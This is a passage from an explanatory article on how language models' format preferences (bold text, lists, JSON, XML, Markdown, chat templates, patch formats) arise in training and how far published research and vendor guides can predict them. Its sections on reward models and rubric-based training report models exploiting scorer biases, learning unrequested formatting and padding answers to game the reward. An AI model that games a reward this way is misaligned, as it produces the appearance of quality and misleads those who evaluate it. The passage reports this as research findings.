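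A little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons with no bold text and another on the same data plus a few pairs in which the bold version won. The extra pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, and raised the win rate for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%. The same proportion of pairs favoring lists raised the win rate for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%.

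They then used these reward models to train language models. Llama-3-8B already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after training, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither feature. The effect was stronger when the language model kept generating new answers and getting new scores during training, which gave it more chances to exploit the reward model's bias. Adding bold text is easier than improving an answer's content, so even a modest bias in the reward can produce a strong format preference.

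### Do newer reward models have the same biases?

These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, but some later ones have similar biases. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on a "style-conflict" set built from human choices between chatbot answers. Four agreed with people in only 20% to 36% of cases, and the fifth in 51%. Because the set was chosen for such conflicts, it probably exaggerates how often the bias would matter in ordinary use. Editing the last layer of the reward models raised average agreement from 33% to 51%, which is about chance.

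Some evidence suggests that reward models have only a weak bias toward long answers, or even prefer short ones. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model picked the longest of five answers for 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and its chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could tell correct from incorrect math solutions. DeBERTa, an older model, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was long and 49.5% when it was short. Skywork-Qwen-8B, a newer model, was right 71.0% of the time when the correct solution was long and 84.9% when it was short.

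Two developers who use different reward models could therefore push their language models toward different habits. The scoring rules can also change these habits. In *How2Everything* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to write step-by-step instructions, which another model scored. When the reward also kept answers close to the length of a reference, they averaged 97 tokens and scored 48.6. Without that term, they averaged 149 tokens and scored 67.0, which *How2Everything* attributes to gaming the scorer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training on checklists. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, though this is only a correlation.

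Length is partly a matter of content, because a longer answer usually contains more information. All of these results concern format habits, such as unrequested bold text and bullet points, which preference training explains well. It doesn't explain well why a model would reason better in plain text than in JSON.

### Why would JSON narrow answers more than YAML?

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to give less varied answers in a particular format. Yun and colleagues asked five fine-tuned models for ten responses to each of many open-ended prompts. On most tasks, responses varied less with the chat template than without it, even at high temperature, which makes sampling more random. On one set of story prompts, Llama-3-8B's responses differed in meaning half as much on average with the template as without it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones restored only a little of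 the variety, and responses still varied little with plain "user" and "assistant" labels.

Requiring JSON also narrowed models' answers in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*. Its author, Tapan Parikh, used 31 prompts such as "Name a tree" and tested four other formats as well. To measure how unusual an answer was, Parikh used *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ (share of the other models' answers that are the same).

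An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter has 2 bits. The average was 1.80 bits in plain text and 1.58 in JSON. The table shows the changes for models that used the requested format correctly at least 90% of the time, along with the most common answer to the prompt "Pick a word":

| Requested format | Average change in surprisal | Answers that were "serendipity" |
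|---|---|---|
| Plain text | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 bits | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 bits | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 bits | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 bits | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 bits | 41% |

The changes for YAML and CSV are not statistically significant, but the other three changes and the difference between JSON and YAML are. These changes are averages across models that differed widely. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly on their own, all toward more common answers in JSON. Some models also had frequent answers that appeared only in JSON. Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a color in all 20 JSON replies but in none of the 20 plain-text replies.

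Parikh's main explanation is training for tool calls. A model calls a tool, such as a search engine or calculator, by writing a request that a program can read, often in JSON or XML. A model that has learned to give one expected value in these formats might carry that behavior over to open questions. The pattern across all 31 prompts fits this explanation. Square brackets widened the range of answers, which is evidence against the idea that any structure narrows it.

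The "Pick a word" results fit an explanation based on tool calls less well, because asking for YAML concentrated the answers as much as asking for JSON did, although models have less reason to use YAML for tool calls. Parikh concludes that pre-training probably also contributes, because text inside a data structure often contains standard values. JSON and XML are also common outside tool calls, and Parikh tested only one wording of the request per format. Forcing the models to produce valid JSON narrowed the answers by only another 0.03 bits, so constrained decoding is not the main cause.

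The explanation remains a hypothesis because the study compares formats but not models with and without tool training. A better test would give one model the same prompts before and after it learns to call tools. If tool training is the cause, the gap between JSON and YAML should be small before training and larger afterward. An even better test would train one copy of the model to call tools in YAML, since YAML should then narrow that copy's answers too.

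### Training on many formats

If repeated exposure to one format creates a preference, exposure to several might weaken it. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models applied this idea to tool calls in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The training data described the available tools in JSON, XML or Markdown, and the models had to write their calls in JSON, XML or a version of XML that also states data types. The nine combinations were not equally common. XML and Markdown each accounted for 40% of the descriptions, and XML for half of the calls.

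The K2 Team added more variety during reinforcement learning. For tasks such as preparing documents, it randomized the names of tools and their inputs, the system prompt and the way results appeared. It also penalized invalid calls. As the 375-billion-parameter model trained on these tasks, the share of attempts with at least one malformed call or call to a nonexistent tool fell from 32.2% to 0.1%, almost entirely within the first 30 steps. The average reward including penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but about half of that gain came from avoiding penalties, not from doing the tasks better.

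The K2 Team hoped this variety would teach models what tools do instead of one particular syntax. But *K2-Horizon* reports no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on a single format, so it does not show how much the variety helped. After reinforcement learning, the models still had trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that runs agents, and the K2 Team used further fine-tuning to address this.

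An error in *K2-Horizon*'s formats could also have been mistaken for a preference for JSON. The compact tool descriptions sometimes left out information that the JSON originals contained. In one case, a model wrote "date_of_birth" where an airline-booking tool required "dob", because the description never listed the correct name. Fixing the omissions raised accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark from 74.7% to 77.0% across six combinations of formats.

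Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, did include a control. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. A model solved a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three wordings right. They fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, in several ways and tested it on questions it had not trained on:

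| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all four formats, the rest multiple choice | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The second and third rows used equal numbers of training examples, so the difference between them comes from the variety of formats. Training only on multiple choice raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 47.7% to 53.2% but did not improve consistency across formats. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The share of questions it solved in all four formats rose from 6.7% to 13.4% with full multi-format training, but only to 6.8% with multiple choice alone.

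These are differences in question type more than in surface form. An open question is harder than a multiple-choice one because it doesn't show the answer, and on a true-or-false question a guess is right half the time. So the experiment does not show that training can remove a preference for surface features such as colons or Markdown. Seleznyov and colleagues came closer to testing that by fine-tuning on varied separators and spacing, which reduced the spread for only one of eight models.

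Even for question types, the preference remained after training. GLM4-9B improved in every format, but most on true-or-false questions, which were already its best, so the gap between its best and worst formats grew from 37.8 to 44.9 points. Of the questions the fully trained model could solve in at least one format, it failed 79% in at least one other.

The gains were also much smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks. Full multi-format training raised accuracy there by 0.9 points on multiple choice, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true-or-false questions. Using a larger model helped more than the training did. Before any of this fine-tuning, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of Liu and colleagues' questions in all four formats, more than the smaller model did after it. Multi-format training raised GLM4-32B's share to 31.1%.

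## Can anyone predict which format will suit a model?

If people could predict a model's format preferences, nobody would need to measure and publish them. Researchers have tried to predict which prompts work best using features of the format, results for other models, human judgment, the model's own choices, and how familiar the prompt is to the model.

### Features of the format

The simplest prediction would be a rule about one feature, such as "put a colon after each label". Sclar and colleagues looked for such features by testing Llama-2-7B on 31 tasks, with 500 random formats per task. For each feature, they compared the accuracy of formats with different choices, such as capital or lowercase labels. They counted two choices as weakly different if the middle halves of their accuracy scores did not overlap, and strongly different if their full ranges, excluding outliers, did not overlap.

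| Feature | Tasks with a weak difference | Tasks with a strong difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separator between a label and its text | 43% | 22% |
| Numbering style, such as letters or Roman numerals | 45% | 10% |
| Spacing between fields | 29% | 1% |
| Capitalization | 3% | 0% |
| Brackets or dots around option numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Space between a word such as "Option" and its number | 0% | 0% |

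Even the separator and the numbering style made no clear difference on most tasks. The result for capitalization is surprising, because changing capitalization alone moved accuracy by 10 points in one of the study's examples. Its effect probably depends on the rest of the format, so a rule about capitals alone cannot capture it.

Without such rules, a program could still search for a good format by changing one element at a time and keeping each change that raised accuracy. This could work if small improvements led toward a good format. To test this, Sclar and colleagues made chains of three formats, each one small edit away from the last. They tested 300 chains on each of 24 tasks and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. This happened in 32.4% of chains on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others. Unrelated scores would give 33.3%, because two of the six possible orders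 of three different scores rise or fall steadily.

Step-by-step search fails under these conditions because one successful edit is no reason to expect another. The score rises after the first edit in three of the six orders, and it rises again in only one of those three. An edit that follows a successful one therefore helps only a third of the time, and the program might as well try formats at random.

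Some of this disorder may be noise. Each score came from 250 examples, so its standard error was up to about three points, and most single edits changed accuracy by less than five points. But the same noise would affect a search that used samples of this size.

Whether a prediction is right can also depend on the scoring method. In the stereotype task, Llama-2-7B did far better without colons when Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the valid answers. When they instead scored the answers the model wrote, the format with colons did better, 61.2% to 33.2%.

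Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt used, based on Llama-2-7B's internal state just before it began to answer. With 100 numbers summarizing the state, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time on every task. With only two numbers, its accuracy varied by task and correlated moderately with the spread (0.42 with one solved example in the prompt and 0.56 with five). The internal state can therefore give some indication of how much format matters for a task, but this analysis doesn't show which format is best.

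### Results from another model

Tests on one model are a poor guide to which small formatting choices will work best on another. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats and checked whether the one that did better on one model also did better on a second. It did for 57% of pairs with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and for 56% with Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was only 61%. These percentages give pairs of nearly tied formats the same weight as pairs with large differences, so agreement may be higher when the differences are large.

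For broader formats, the comparison of GPT models by He and colleagues gives a mixed picture. This table shows the best and worst format for each model:

| Task | GPT-3.5, both versions | GPT-4, older version | GPT-4, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | JSON / Markdown | Markdown / JSON | Markdown / JSON |
| Financial documents | Plain text / YAML | YAML / plain text | YAML / plain text |
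| HumanEval (programming) | JSON / plain text | Plain text / JSON | Markdown / plain text |
| FIND (describing functions) | Plain text / Markdown | Plain text / Markdown | Markdown / plain text |
| Translating Java to C# | JSON / plain text | Markdown / plain text | Markdown / plain text |
| Translating C# to Java | JSON / plain text | JSON / plain text | JSON / plain text |
| HumanEval-X (translating code) | YAML / plain text | JSON / plain text | JSON / plain text |

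The two GPT-3.5 versions have the same format preferences on every task, but this barely tests whether preferences transfer between models, because the two versions' scores are almost identical. He et al. chose them to compare limits on prompt length. The two GPT-4 versions have the same best format and the same worst format on five of the seven tasks.

Transfer between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was much worse. On MMLU and the financial documents, GPT-3.5's best format was the worst for both versions of GPT-4. He and colleagues also measured how far the models' sets of best formats overlapped, counting every format that was statistically tied with the top one:

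overlap = formats among the best for both models / formats among the best for either.

The overlap was above 0.7 between the two GPT-3.5 versions and often below 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With four formats and one task, any value below 0.2 must be zero, so in those cases the models shared no best format.

Yet plain text was the worst format for all four models on all three code-translation tasks. This could be a shared preference, but the plain-text prompts may also have differed in wording from the others, as they did for the financial documents.

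Results for the same model on another task are not a reliable guide either. Reusing each model's best format from another set of image questions fixed three models' poor scores on A-OKVQA, but on the other datasets that Rosenthal and colleagues tested, the average change from the default format was only between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

### Rules written by people

Multiple-choice tests offer a broader choice, between *symbol scoring* and *cloze scoring*. With symbol scoring, the prompt lists the options, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability. With cloze scoring, the prompt leaves the options out. A program calculates how probable the text of each option is as a continuation, usually as an average per token so that long options are not at a disadvantage:

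score = (1/n) × sum of log p(token | question and earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens in the option.

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 22 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. They also wrote rules that assigned cloze scoring to questions that an option could complete to form a coherent statement, and symbol scoring to questions that required comparing the options. They labeled 200 training questions per benchmark by these rules and trained a small classifier to label the rest.

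The last two columns of this table compare two ways of choosing a method for each question against always using the model's better single method. The "learned choice" is a later attempt that used the models' own results instead of human rules.

| Benchmark | Symbol | Cloze | Human rules | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% | −1.4 points | +0.4 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% | −3.5 points | +0.3 points |
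| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | −7.9 points | −1.2 points |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% | −17.0 points | +0.7 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% | −0.3 points | +0.7 points |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% | −0.3 points | +5.7 points |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% | −6.2 points | +7.4 points |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% | −1.2 points | +7.0 points |

The human rules lowered average accuracy on all eight benchmarks. The loss on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, is about what we would expect if the rules had assigned a little over half of the questions to cloze scoring, which is 30 points less accurate there.

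But this doesn't show that people can't predict the better method. A much simpler rule would have picked the method with the better average on every benchmark: use symbol scoring for ordinary questions, and cloze scoring for the three benchmarks that ask for a continuation or a missing word (HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande). The detailed rules did worse because they overrode this choice for individual questions. The classifier that applied them may also have made mistakes.

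Expert predictions also failed in *Prompt Design at Scale*. Before testing how well models recall facts from long documents, Eliav preregistered two possible rankings. In one, all structured formats would help about equally, and in the other, tables would do best. Eliav describes the first ranking in two ways, with either prose or plain text doing worst. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 contradict both versions, as well as the second ranking, because prose was the best format at 256,000 tokens and plain text was the best at 512,000.

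### A shared preference that one example can reverse

The split between symbol and cloze scoring is the best evidence that many models share a format preference. Lee, Jung and colleagues attribute the split to the task. A model trained to continue text should be good at judging continuations, while a question such as "Which of the following is a renewable energy source?" makes little sense without the options.

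However, their detailed results show that the preference for cloze scoring also depends on the model and the prompt. These are three models' scores on HellaSwag:

| Model | Solved examples in the prompt | Symbol | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 25.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 50.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B Base | 0 | 36.1% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-14B Base | 1 | 89.9% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B Instruct | 0 | 86.3% | 80.7% |
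| Mistral Small 24B Instruct | 1 | 93.2% | 80.5% |

A single solved example reversed the format preference of all six Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, including Qwen3-14B Base. Mistral Small 24B Instruct did better with symbol scoring on all eight benchmarks even without an example.

The wording of the prompt probably explains much of this. The HellaSwag prompt for symbol scoring lists four possible endings and then stops at "Completion:", with no instruction to answer with a letter, so a model could reasonably write an ending instead. One solved example shows that the answer should be a letter, and a capable model can then compare the options. The low symbol scores therefore partly reflect an unclear prompt, and they are weak evidence that stronger models would also do better with cloze scoring.

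### A classifier that may have known the answers

Lee, Jung and colleagues then used the models' own results to choose a method for each question. They ran a model on the training questions with both methods and labeled each question with the method that worked. If both worked, they chose the method that picked the answer more decisively, or dropped the question if there was little difference. A classifier trained on these labels produced the gains in the "learned choice" column above. They conclude that models have method preferences on individual questions that people cannot reliably identify.

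There may be a simpler explanation. The paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. This could mean the position of the correct option, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the classifier also received it during testing. If it did, it could have exploited any model that always picks the same letter. Such a model is right with symbol scoring whenever that letter is the correct one. The classifier could send exactly those questions to symbol scoring and the rest to cloze scoring, with the result

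accuracy = s + (1 − s) × c,

where s is the accuracy with symbol scoring and c the accuracy with cloze scoring. The formula assumes that cloze scoring works equally well wherever the correct option appears in the list.

Several models scored between 25.1% and 25.3% with symbol scoring on HellaSwag, which has four options per question. That is what a model would score by always choosing the same letter. The formula comes close to the reported results:

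| Model and benchmark | Symbol | Cloze | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 25.1% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PIQA | 49.1% | 76.7% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 25.2% | 78.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA | 51.6% | 81.2% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 25.3% | 78.6% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Mistral 7B, PIQA | 52.8% | 81.2% | 91.1% | 88.8% |

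The classifier could have produced this match without access to the answers. It was trained on thousands of questions from the same benchmarks, so it could have learned to solve such questions and to use symbol scoring whenever the answer was the model's usual letter. Either way, the gain would come from information about the correct answer, not from a format that suits the question. On SocialIQA, the only benchmark not in its training data, the average gain was 0.07 points.

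The same problem affects the evidence for transfer between models. A classifier trained on the majority vote of three models produced nearly the same gains on HellaSwag and PIQA for many of the other models. Lee, Jung and colleagues take this as a sign of shared preferences, but it could also happen if the models tend to pick the same letter when they don't understand the prompt. Repeating the experiment without the answer's position, and with the options in several orders, would help settle the question.

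### Asking the model

Models might know which formats suit them. Rosenthal and colleagues tested this by showing seven models the choices behind their 48 formats for image questions and asking each model which it preferred. They then ranked each model's choice by its actual accuracy, averaged over five datasets. A random choice would have an average rank of 24.5:

| Model | Chosen labels | Chosen punctuation | Options separated by | Average rank |
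|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV | Uppercase letters | Closing bracket | Line breaks | 5.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Uppercase letters | Colon | Line breaks | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Uppercase letters | Colon | Line breaks | 7.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | Uppercase letters | Colon | Line breaks | 9.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | Uppercase letters | Colon | Line breaks | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 | Uppercase letters | Colon | Line breaks | 14.4 |
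| Phi-4 | Numbers | Dot | Commas | 34.0 |

Six of the seven models chose well, but this is weak evidence that models can predict which format will suit them. Five of the six chose the same conventional layout, and the sixth changed only the punctuation. A person who had never used these models could easily have made the same choice. Only Phi-4 chose an unusual format, and it was worse than a random choice would be on average.

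The results show that a conventional layout can be a good default for several models, which is an exception to Sclar and colleagues' suggestion that formats are not inherently good or bad. But it may not be the best choice for a particular model. LLaVA-1.5's chosen format ranked seventh on average but was 3.1% less accurate than its best format.

A better test of self-knowledge would give each model the formats that other models chose. If models can predict which formats suit them, each should do better with its own choice than with the others'. The models in this study had only about 4 to 7 billion parameters, and much stronger models might be better at choosing formats.

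### Familiar prompts

*Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

Text that is familiar to a model has low perplexity. If models work best with what they saw often in training, prompts with lower perplexity should give better results. Someone could then rank prompts by perplexity without knowing the right answers, as long as the model's probabilities are available.

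Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that, across a wide range of tasks, lower perplexity strongly predicted better performance among reasonable prompts for the same task. They started with prompts written by people, then made more by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into another language and back.

A year later, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, reached the opposite conclusion. They varied grammar, such as mood and tense, and swapped in synonyms without changing the meaning. Perplexity, word frequency, ambiguity and prompt length did not generally explain which prompts worked best. Prompts also transferred poorly between datasets and between models.

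Both studies varied the wording of prompts, so neither directly tests whether perplexity predicts format preferences. It may not work for small changes, because perplexity averages over the whole prompt and a missing colon or space affects only a few tokens. Suppose that removing a colon from a 200-token prompt makes two tokens an eighth as probable as before and leaves the others unchanged. Perplexity then rises by only about 2%, although formatting changes this small have moved accuracy by 20 points or more. A measure computed only on the tokens near the change, or on those just before the answer, might work better.

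### Does the task decide the broad choices?

These results could be reconciled if broad format choices depend on the task, while fine details such as spacing depend on the model. The symbol and cloze results partly fit this idea, as do the poor performance of plain text in code translation and the weak agreement between models on separators and spaces.

But there are exceptions on both sides. JSON and Markdown are broad choices, yet on the same exam questions GPT-3.5 did better with one and GPT-4 with the other. In Eliav's tests on long documents, plain text was the worst format for one Claude model and the best for another, although the documents differed in length between the two models. Punctuation and line breaks are fine details, yet one layout worked fairly well for five models. The effect of fine details also depends on the task, since capital letters helped on one of Sclar and colleagues'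 tasks and hurt on another.

A format's effect seems easier to predict when the format changes what the model has to do. Cloze scoring hides the other answer options from the model, so it should do badly on questions that require comparing them, and it did for all the model families Lee, Jung and colleagues tested. An answer format with no room for reasoning should likewise hurt on problems that take several steps. Predictions like these can rule out some bad formats before testing, but they help little in choosing between two reasonable ones, such as Markdown and plain text. That choice still requires a test on the particular model and task.

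## What can users find out about a model's format preferences today?

The companies that make the strongest models publish plenty of advice about formatting, but few scores that compare formats. Most of the advice is in prompting guides, which the companies rewrite as new models come out.

### XML, Markdown or JSON?

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting instructions, background and examples in separate XML tags because this "reduces misinterpretation". The guide gives no measurements to support this.

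In 2025, Anthropic illustrated the same advice with pairs of prompts. In one pair, Claude had to write a short financial report in list form. Without tags it wrote a letter to investors, and with tags it wrote a concise list. The tagged prompt also had numbered instructions and extra facts about the company and its investors, so although the tags may have helped, readers can't tell from this example how much.

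Anthropic also wrote then that it had not trained Claude on any particular "best" tags. This suggests that the choice of tag names matters little, but it doesn't show whether Claude saw more XML in training than other models did. In *Separating Instruction from Content*, Mayne recalls a period when Claude seemed to prefer XML and GPT models seemed to prefer Markdown. He guesses that Anthropic often trained on whole documents with their XML left in. Outsiders can't check this without the training data.

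OpenAI has been more specific about one older model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends starting with Markdown, and adds that XML also performs well. For prompts that contain many documents, OpenAI compared three layouts, which look like this:

```
<doc id='1' title='Foxes'>Foxes eat berries.</doc>

ID: 1 | TITLE: Foxes | CONTENT: Foxes eat berries.

[{'id': 1, 'title': 'Foxes', 'content': 'Foxes eat berries.'}]
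```

The first two did well in OpenAI's tests, while JSON "performed particularly poorly". This warning is useful because it specifies a model, a task and a format to avoid. But it doesn't include scores, so a developer can't tell how much switching away from JSON would help. It also may not apply to other models or tasks. In McMillan's tests on database descriptions, JSON was close to the best format on average.

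It is also unclear whether the warning still holds for OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has no advice on choosing between Markdown, XML and JSON. A more general OpenAI guide, which uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples, recommends Markdown for the sections of a prompt and XML tags around supporting documents, again without figures.

Google advises Gemini 3 users to pick either XML tags or Markdown headings and use them consistently, whereas OpenAI suggests combining the two. Each recommendation could be right for the company's own models, or the choice could make no difference. In an older slide deck, Google warned that "small tweaks can lead to large changes in the output". In *Gemini 3 Prompting*, Schmid offers an XML template but cautions that no template is perfect and that developers should measure what works for them.

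### Before or after the documents?

Prompt order, though not strictly format, shows how much advice can differ between models. When a prompt contains long documents, Anthropic recommends putting them first and the question last, as does Google Cloud for Gemini 3. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI found that instructions worked best both before and after the documents, and that instructions given only once worked better before them.

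In 2025, Anthropic wrote that putting the question at the end of the prompt could improve responses "by up to 30% in tests". In its current guide, Anthropic still claims an improvement for all models but no longer gives a number. The old figure was hard to use because "up to" describes only the best case, and because a 30% improvement on a score of 50% could mean 65% if it is relative or 80% if it is absolute.

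The order of a model's input can also change when the user's request stays the same. Developers can send instructions to OpenAI's models in a separate field. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's software places these instructions after the rest of the input, which it didn't do for earlier models. OpenAI explains how this affects the cost of repeated requests, but not whether it affects the answers. It might, since how well models obeyed rules in Eliav's tests depended on where the rules were placed.

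### A score with its prompt

In its GPT-4.1 guide, OpenAI reports the measured effect of one format choice. Developers can describe tools in a dedicated field of the request or in the prompt itself. Using the dedicated field raised the pass rate by 2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI attributes the gain to keeping the model "in distribution", which means keeping its input close to its training data.

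The 2% effect is small. On 500 problems, it amounts to ten problems if it means two percentage points, or about five if it means a relative increase. GPT-4.1's best score was 55%, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a single run of each version could differ this much by chance. Adding three reminders to the prompt, to keep going, use its tools and plan, raised the score by close to 20%.

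OpenAI also published the full prompt behind the 55%, so anyone can see its format. The prompt has Markdown headings, numbered steps and several instructions in capital letters, although OpenAI advises in the same guide that capitals are generally unnecessary. Readers can't tell how much the score depends on these choices, because OpenAI gives no range of scores for the same instructions in other formats.

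### New versions, new habits

Anthropic publishes a guide for each of its recent models that lists changes in behavior, including some format habits. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, earlier models overused bullet points and bold text in chat, so many developers added rules against them. Fable 5.1 tends to use too little formatting, so Anthropic advises developers to remove the old rules or replace them with a rule about when formatting is appropriate.

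OpenAI also says in its GPT-5 guide, quoted in the forum post *FYI*, that GPT-5 does not use Markdown in its final answers by default when developers call it from their own software, because some applications can't display it.

Anthropic suggests that removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the answer. This would be simple to test, and measuring the effect would be useful because it would show how much the format a model reads affects the format it writes.

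Two of Anthropic's guides list JSON among the changes. The Claude Sonnet 5.5 guide lists "JSON output on reasoning tasks", and the Claude Haiku 5.5 guide lists "JSON output with your own tools". In November 2025, Anthropic promised that structured outputs, its feature for enforcing an exact answer format, worked "without any impact to model performance". Such a general promise is weak evidence about models released later, though it may have been true of the models available then.

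Some changes remove a way of controlling format. Developers could once *prefill* Claude's answer by writing its first few characters and having the model continue from there. An opening brace, for example, would push the model to write JSON. Since Claude 4.6, a prefilled request returns an error. Anthropic recommends using structured outputs instead, or asking for the format and retrying if the model gets it wrong.

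Both companies tell developers to run their own tests. Anthropic asks them to assume that any technique that names a model was measured only on that model. OpenAI warns that even two snapshots from the same family could produce different results, and recommends tying an application to one snapshot. The advice is sensible, but each developer has to rediscover the differences.

### How a model edits a file

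A coding agent can change a file by rewriting the whole file or by writing a *patch*, which describes only the changes. A program then applies the patch, so the model has to write it in a format the program accepts.

GPT-4.1 has a documented preference of this kind, or at least a documented reason to have one. OpenAI trained the model extensively on a patch format of its own, which looks like this:

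```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: greet.py
@@ def greet():
-    print("Hi")
+    print("Hello")
*** End Patch
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. There are no line numbers, so the program finds the right place from the surrounding code, normally three lines on each side, and from the name of the function or class if that isn't enough. OpenAI published the format along with the program it used in training, so developers can build tools that match.

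A mismatch could be hard to notice. In OpenAI's setup for SWE-bench, the tool always printed "Done!", even when it failed to apply the patch, so the model had to look for warnings printed earlier.

OpenAI adds that GPT-4.1 is good at writing patches in any format if it gets clear instructions and examples. The training makes OpenAI's format a sensible default, but developers would need to know what share of edits succeed in each format to tell how much accuracy they would lose by using another one.

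The preferred way of editing can also change between versions of a model. Claude Fable 5.1 is more likely than Claude Fable 5 to rewrite a whole text file instead of making a targeted edit. Anthropic notes that the resulting file is usually the same, so the difference mostly affects time and cost. With an added instruction to edit "surgically", Fable 5.1 behaves like Fable 5 on small and medium changes. Anthropic doesn't state how often either model rewrites whole files, a figure that would help developers estimate the cost of switching.

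### Published templates can still be wrong

Users of open-weight models can usually read the chat template, while users of closed models often can't. According to an article in the newsletter *Asimov's Addendum*, OpenAI documented ChatML, the template for its chat models, in March 2023, and many developers of open models copied it. Five months later, OpenAI announced that it would stop documenting changes. It later published *harmony*, the template for its open-weight gpt-oss models. When the article appeared, Anthropic and other leading developers had not disclosed their templates.

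Harmony shows how much a template can add to a short question. It inserts the current date, the model's knowledge cutoff date, how long the model should reason, and a list of *channels*, which separate the model's reasoning and tool calls from its final answer. It also relabels a developer's system message as a "developer" message and uses the real system message for the settings.

These details can affect the bill as well as the answer. Providers charge as little as a tenth of the normal price for text a model has already processed, if everything before it is unchanged. Harmony puts the reasoning setting at the beginning of the prompt, so changing it after 120,000 tokens of conversation means paying full price for all of them again, up to ten times the discounted price. *Asimov's Addendum* reports the same behavior in two closed models, o1 and o4-mini.

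The article describes harmony as very similar to the template for OpenAI's closed models, based on OpenAI's remark that harmony mimics the Responses API, the interface through which developers send requests. Harmony could resemble that interface and still differ from the hidden text behind it.

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on harmony and warns that they "will not work correctly" without it. Services that host the models normally apply it for the user, but they can get it wrong. A user on Hugging Face found a problem in the default template for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models. It listed "commentary", a channel for tool calls, as available even when a request had no tools attached. The user removed this one channel from the list and ran parts of a tool-calling benchmark again, without using the dedicated field for tools:

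| Test | Default template | Without "commentary" |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python calls | 1.8% | 36.6% |
| Simple Java calls | 18.0% | 60.5% |
| Simple JavaScript calls | 13.0% | 56.5% |
| Multi-turn tasks | 0.2% | 14.6% |
| Recognizing that no tool fits | 99.9% | 93.8% |

The last row helps explain the others, because a model that never produces a readable tool call gets nearly everything right when the correct response is to call nothing and nearly everything wrong otherwise. The default template may have led the model to write its calls in the commentary channel, where the scoring program could not find them. If so, the low scores are due more to lost calls than to an inability to choose the right tool. These are one user's results, not OpenAI's, but the changes are too large to dismiss as noise.

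Other users have reported related problems with gpt-oss-120b, the larger model. *Errors in chat template compared to spec* lists differences between the template supplied with the model and OpenAI's description of harmony, mostly in how they handle tool calls. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer using Microsoft's hosting service reports that everything worked for questions that needed a couple of tool calls, but that with about five or more, the model sometimes produced a raw call in harmony markup, which the developer's software treated as the final answer.

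Some template errors do less damage. According to *Asimov's Addendum*, Llama-2 scored 53.1% with its template and 46.3% with none. Users can find such errors when the template is published, but a user of a closed model who gets poor results cannot check whether the template is at fault.

### What remains out of sight

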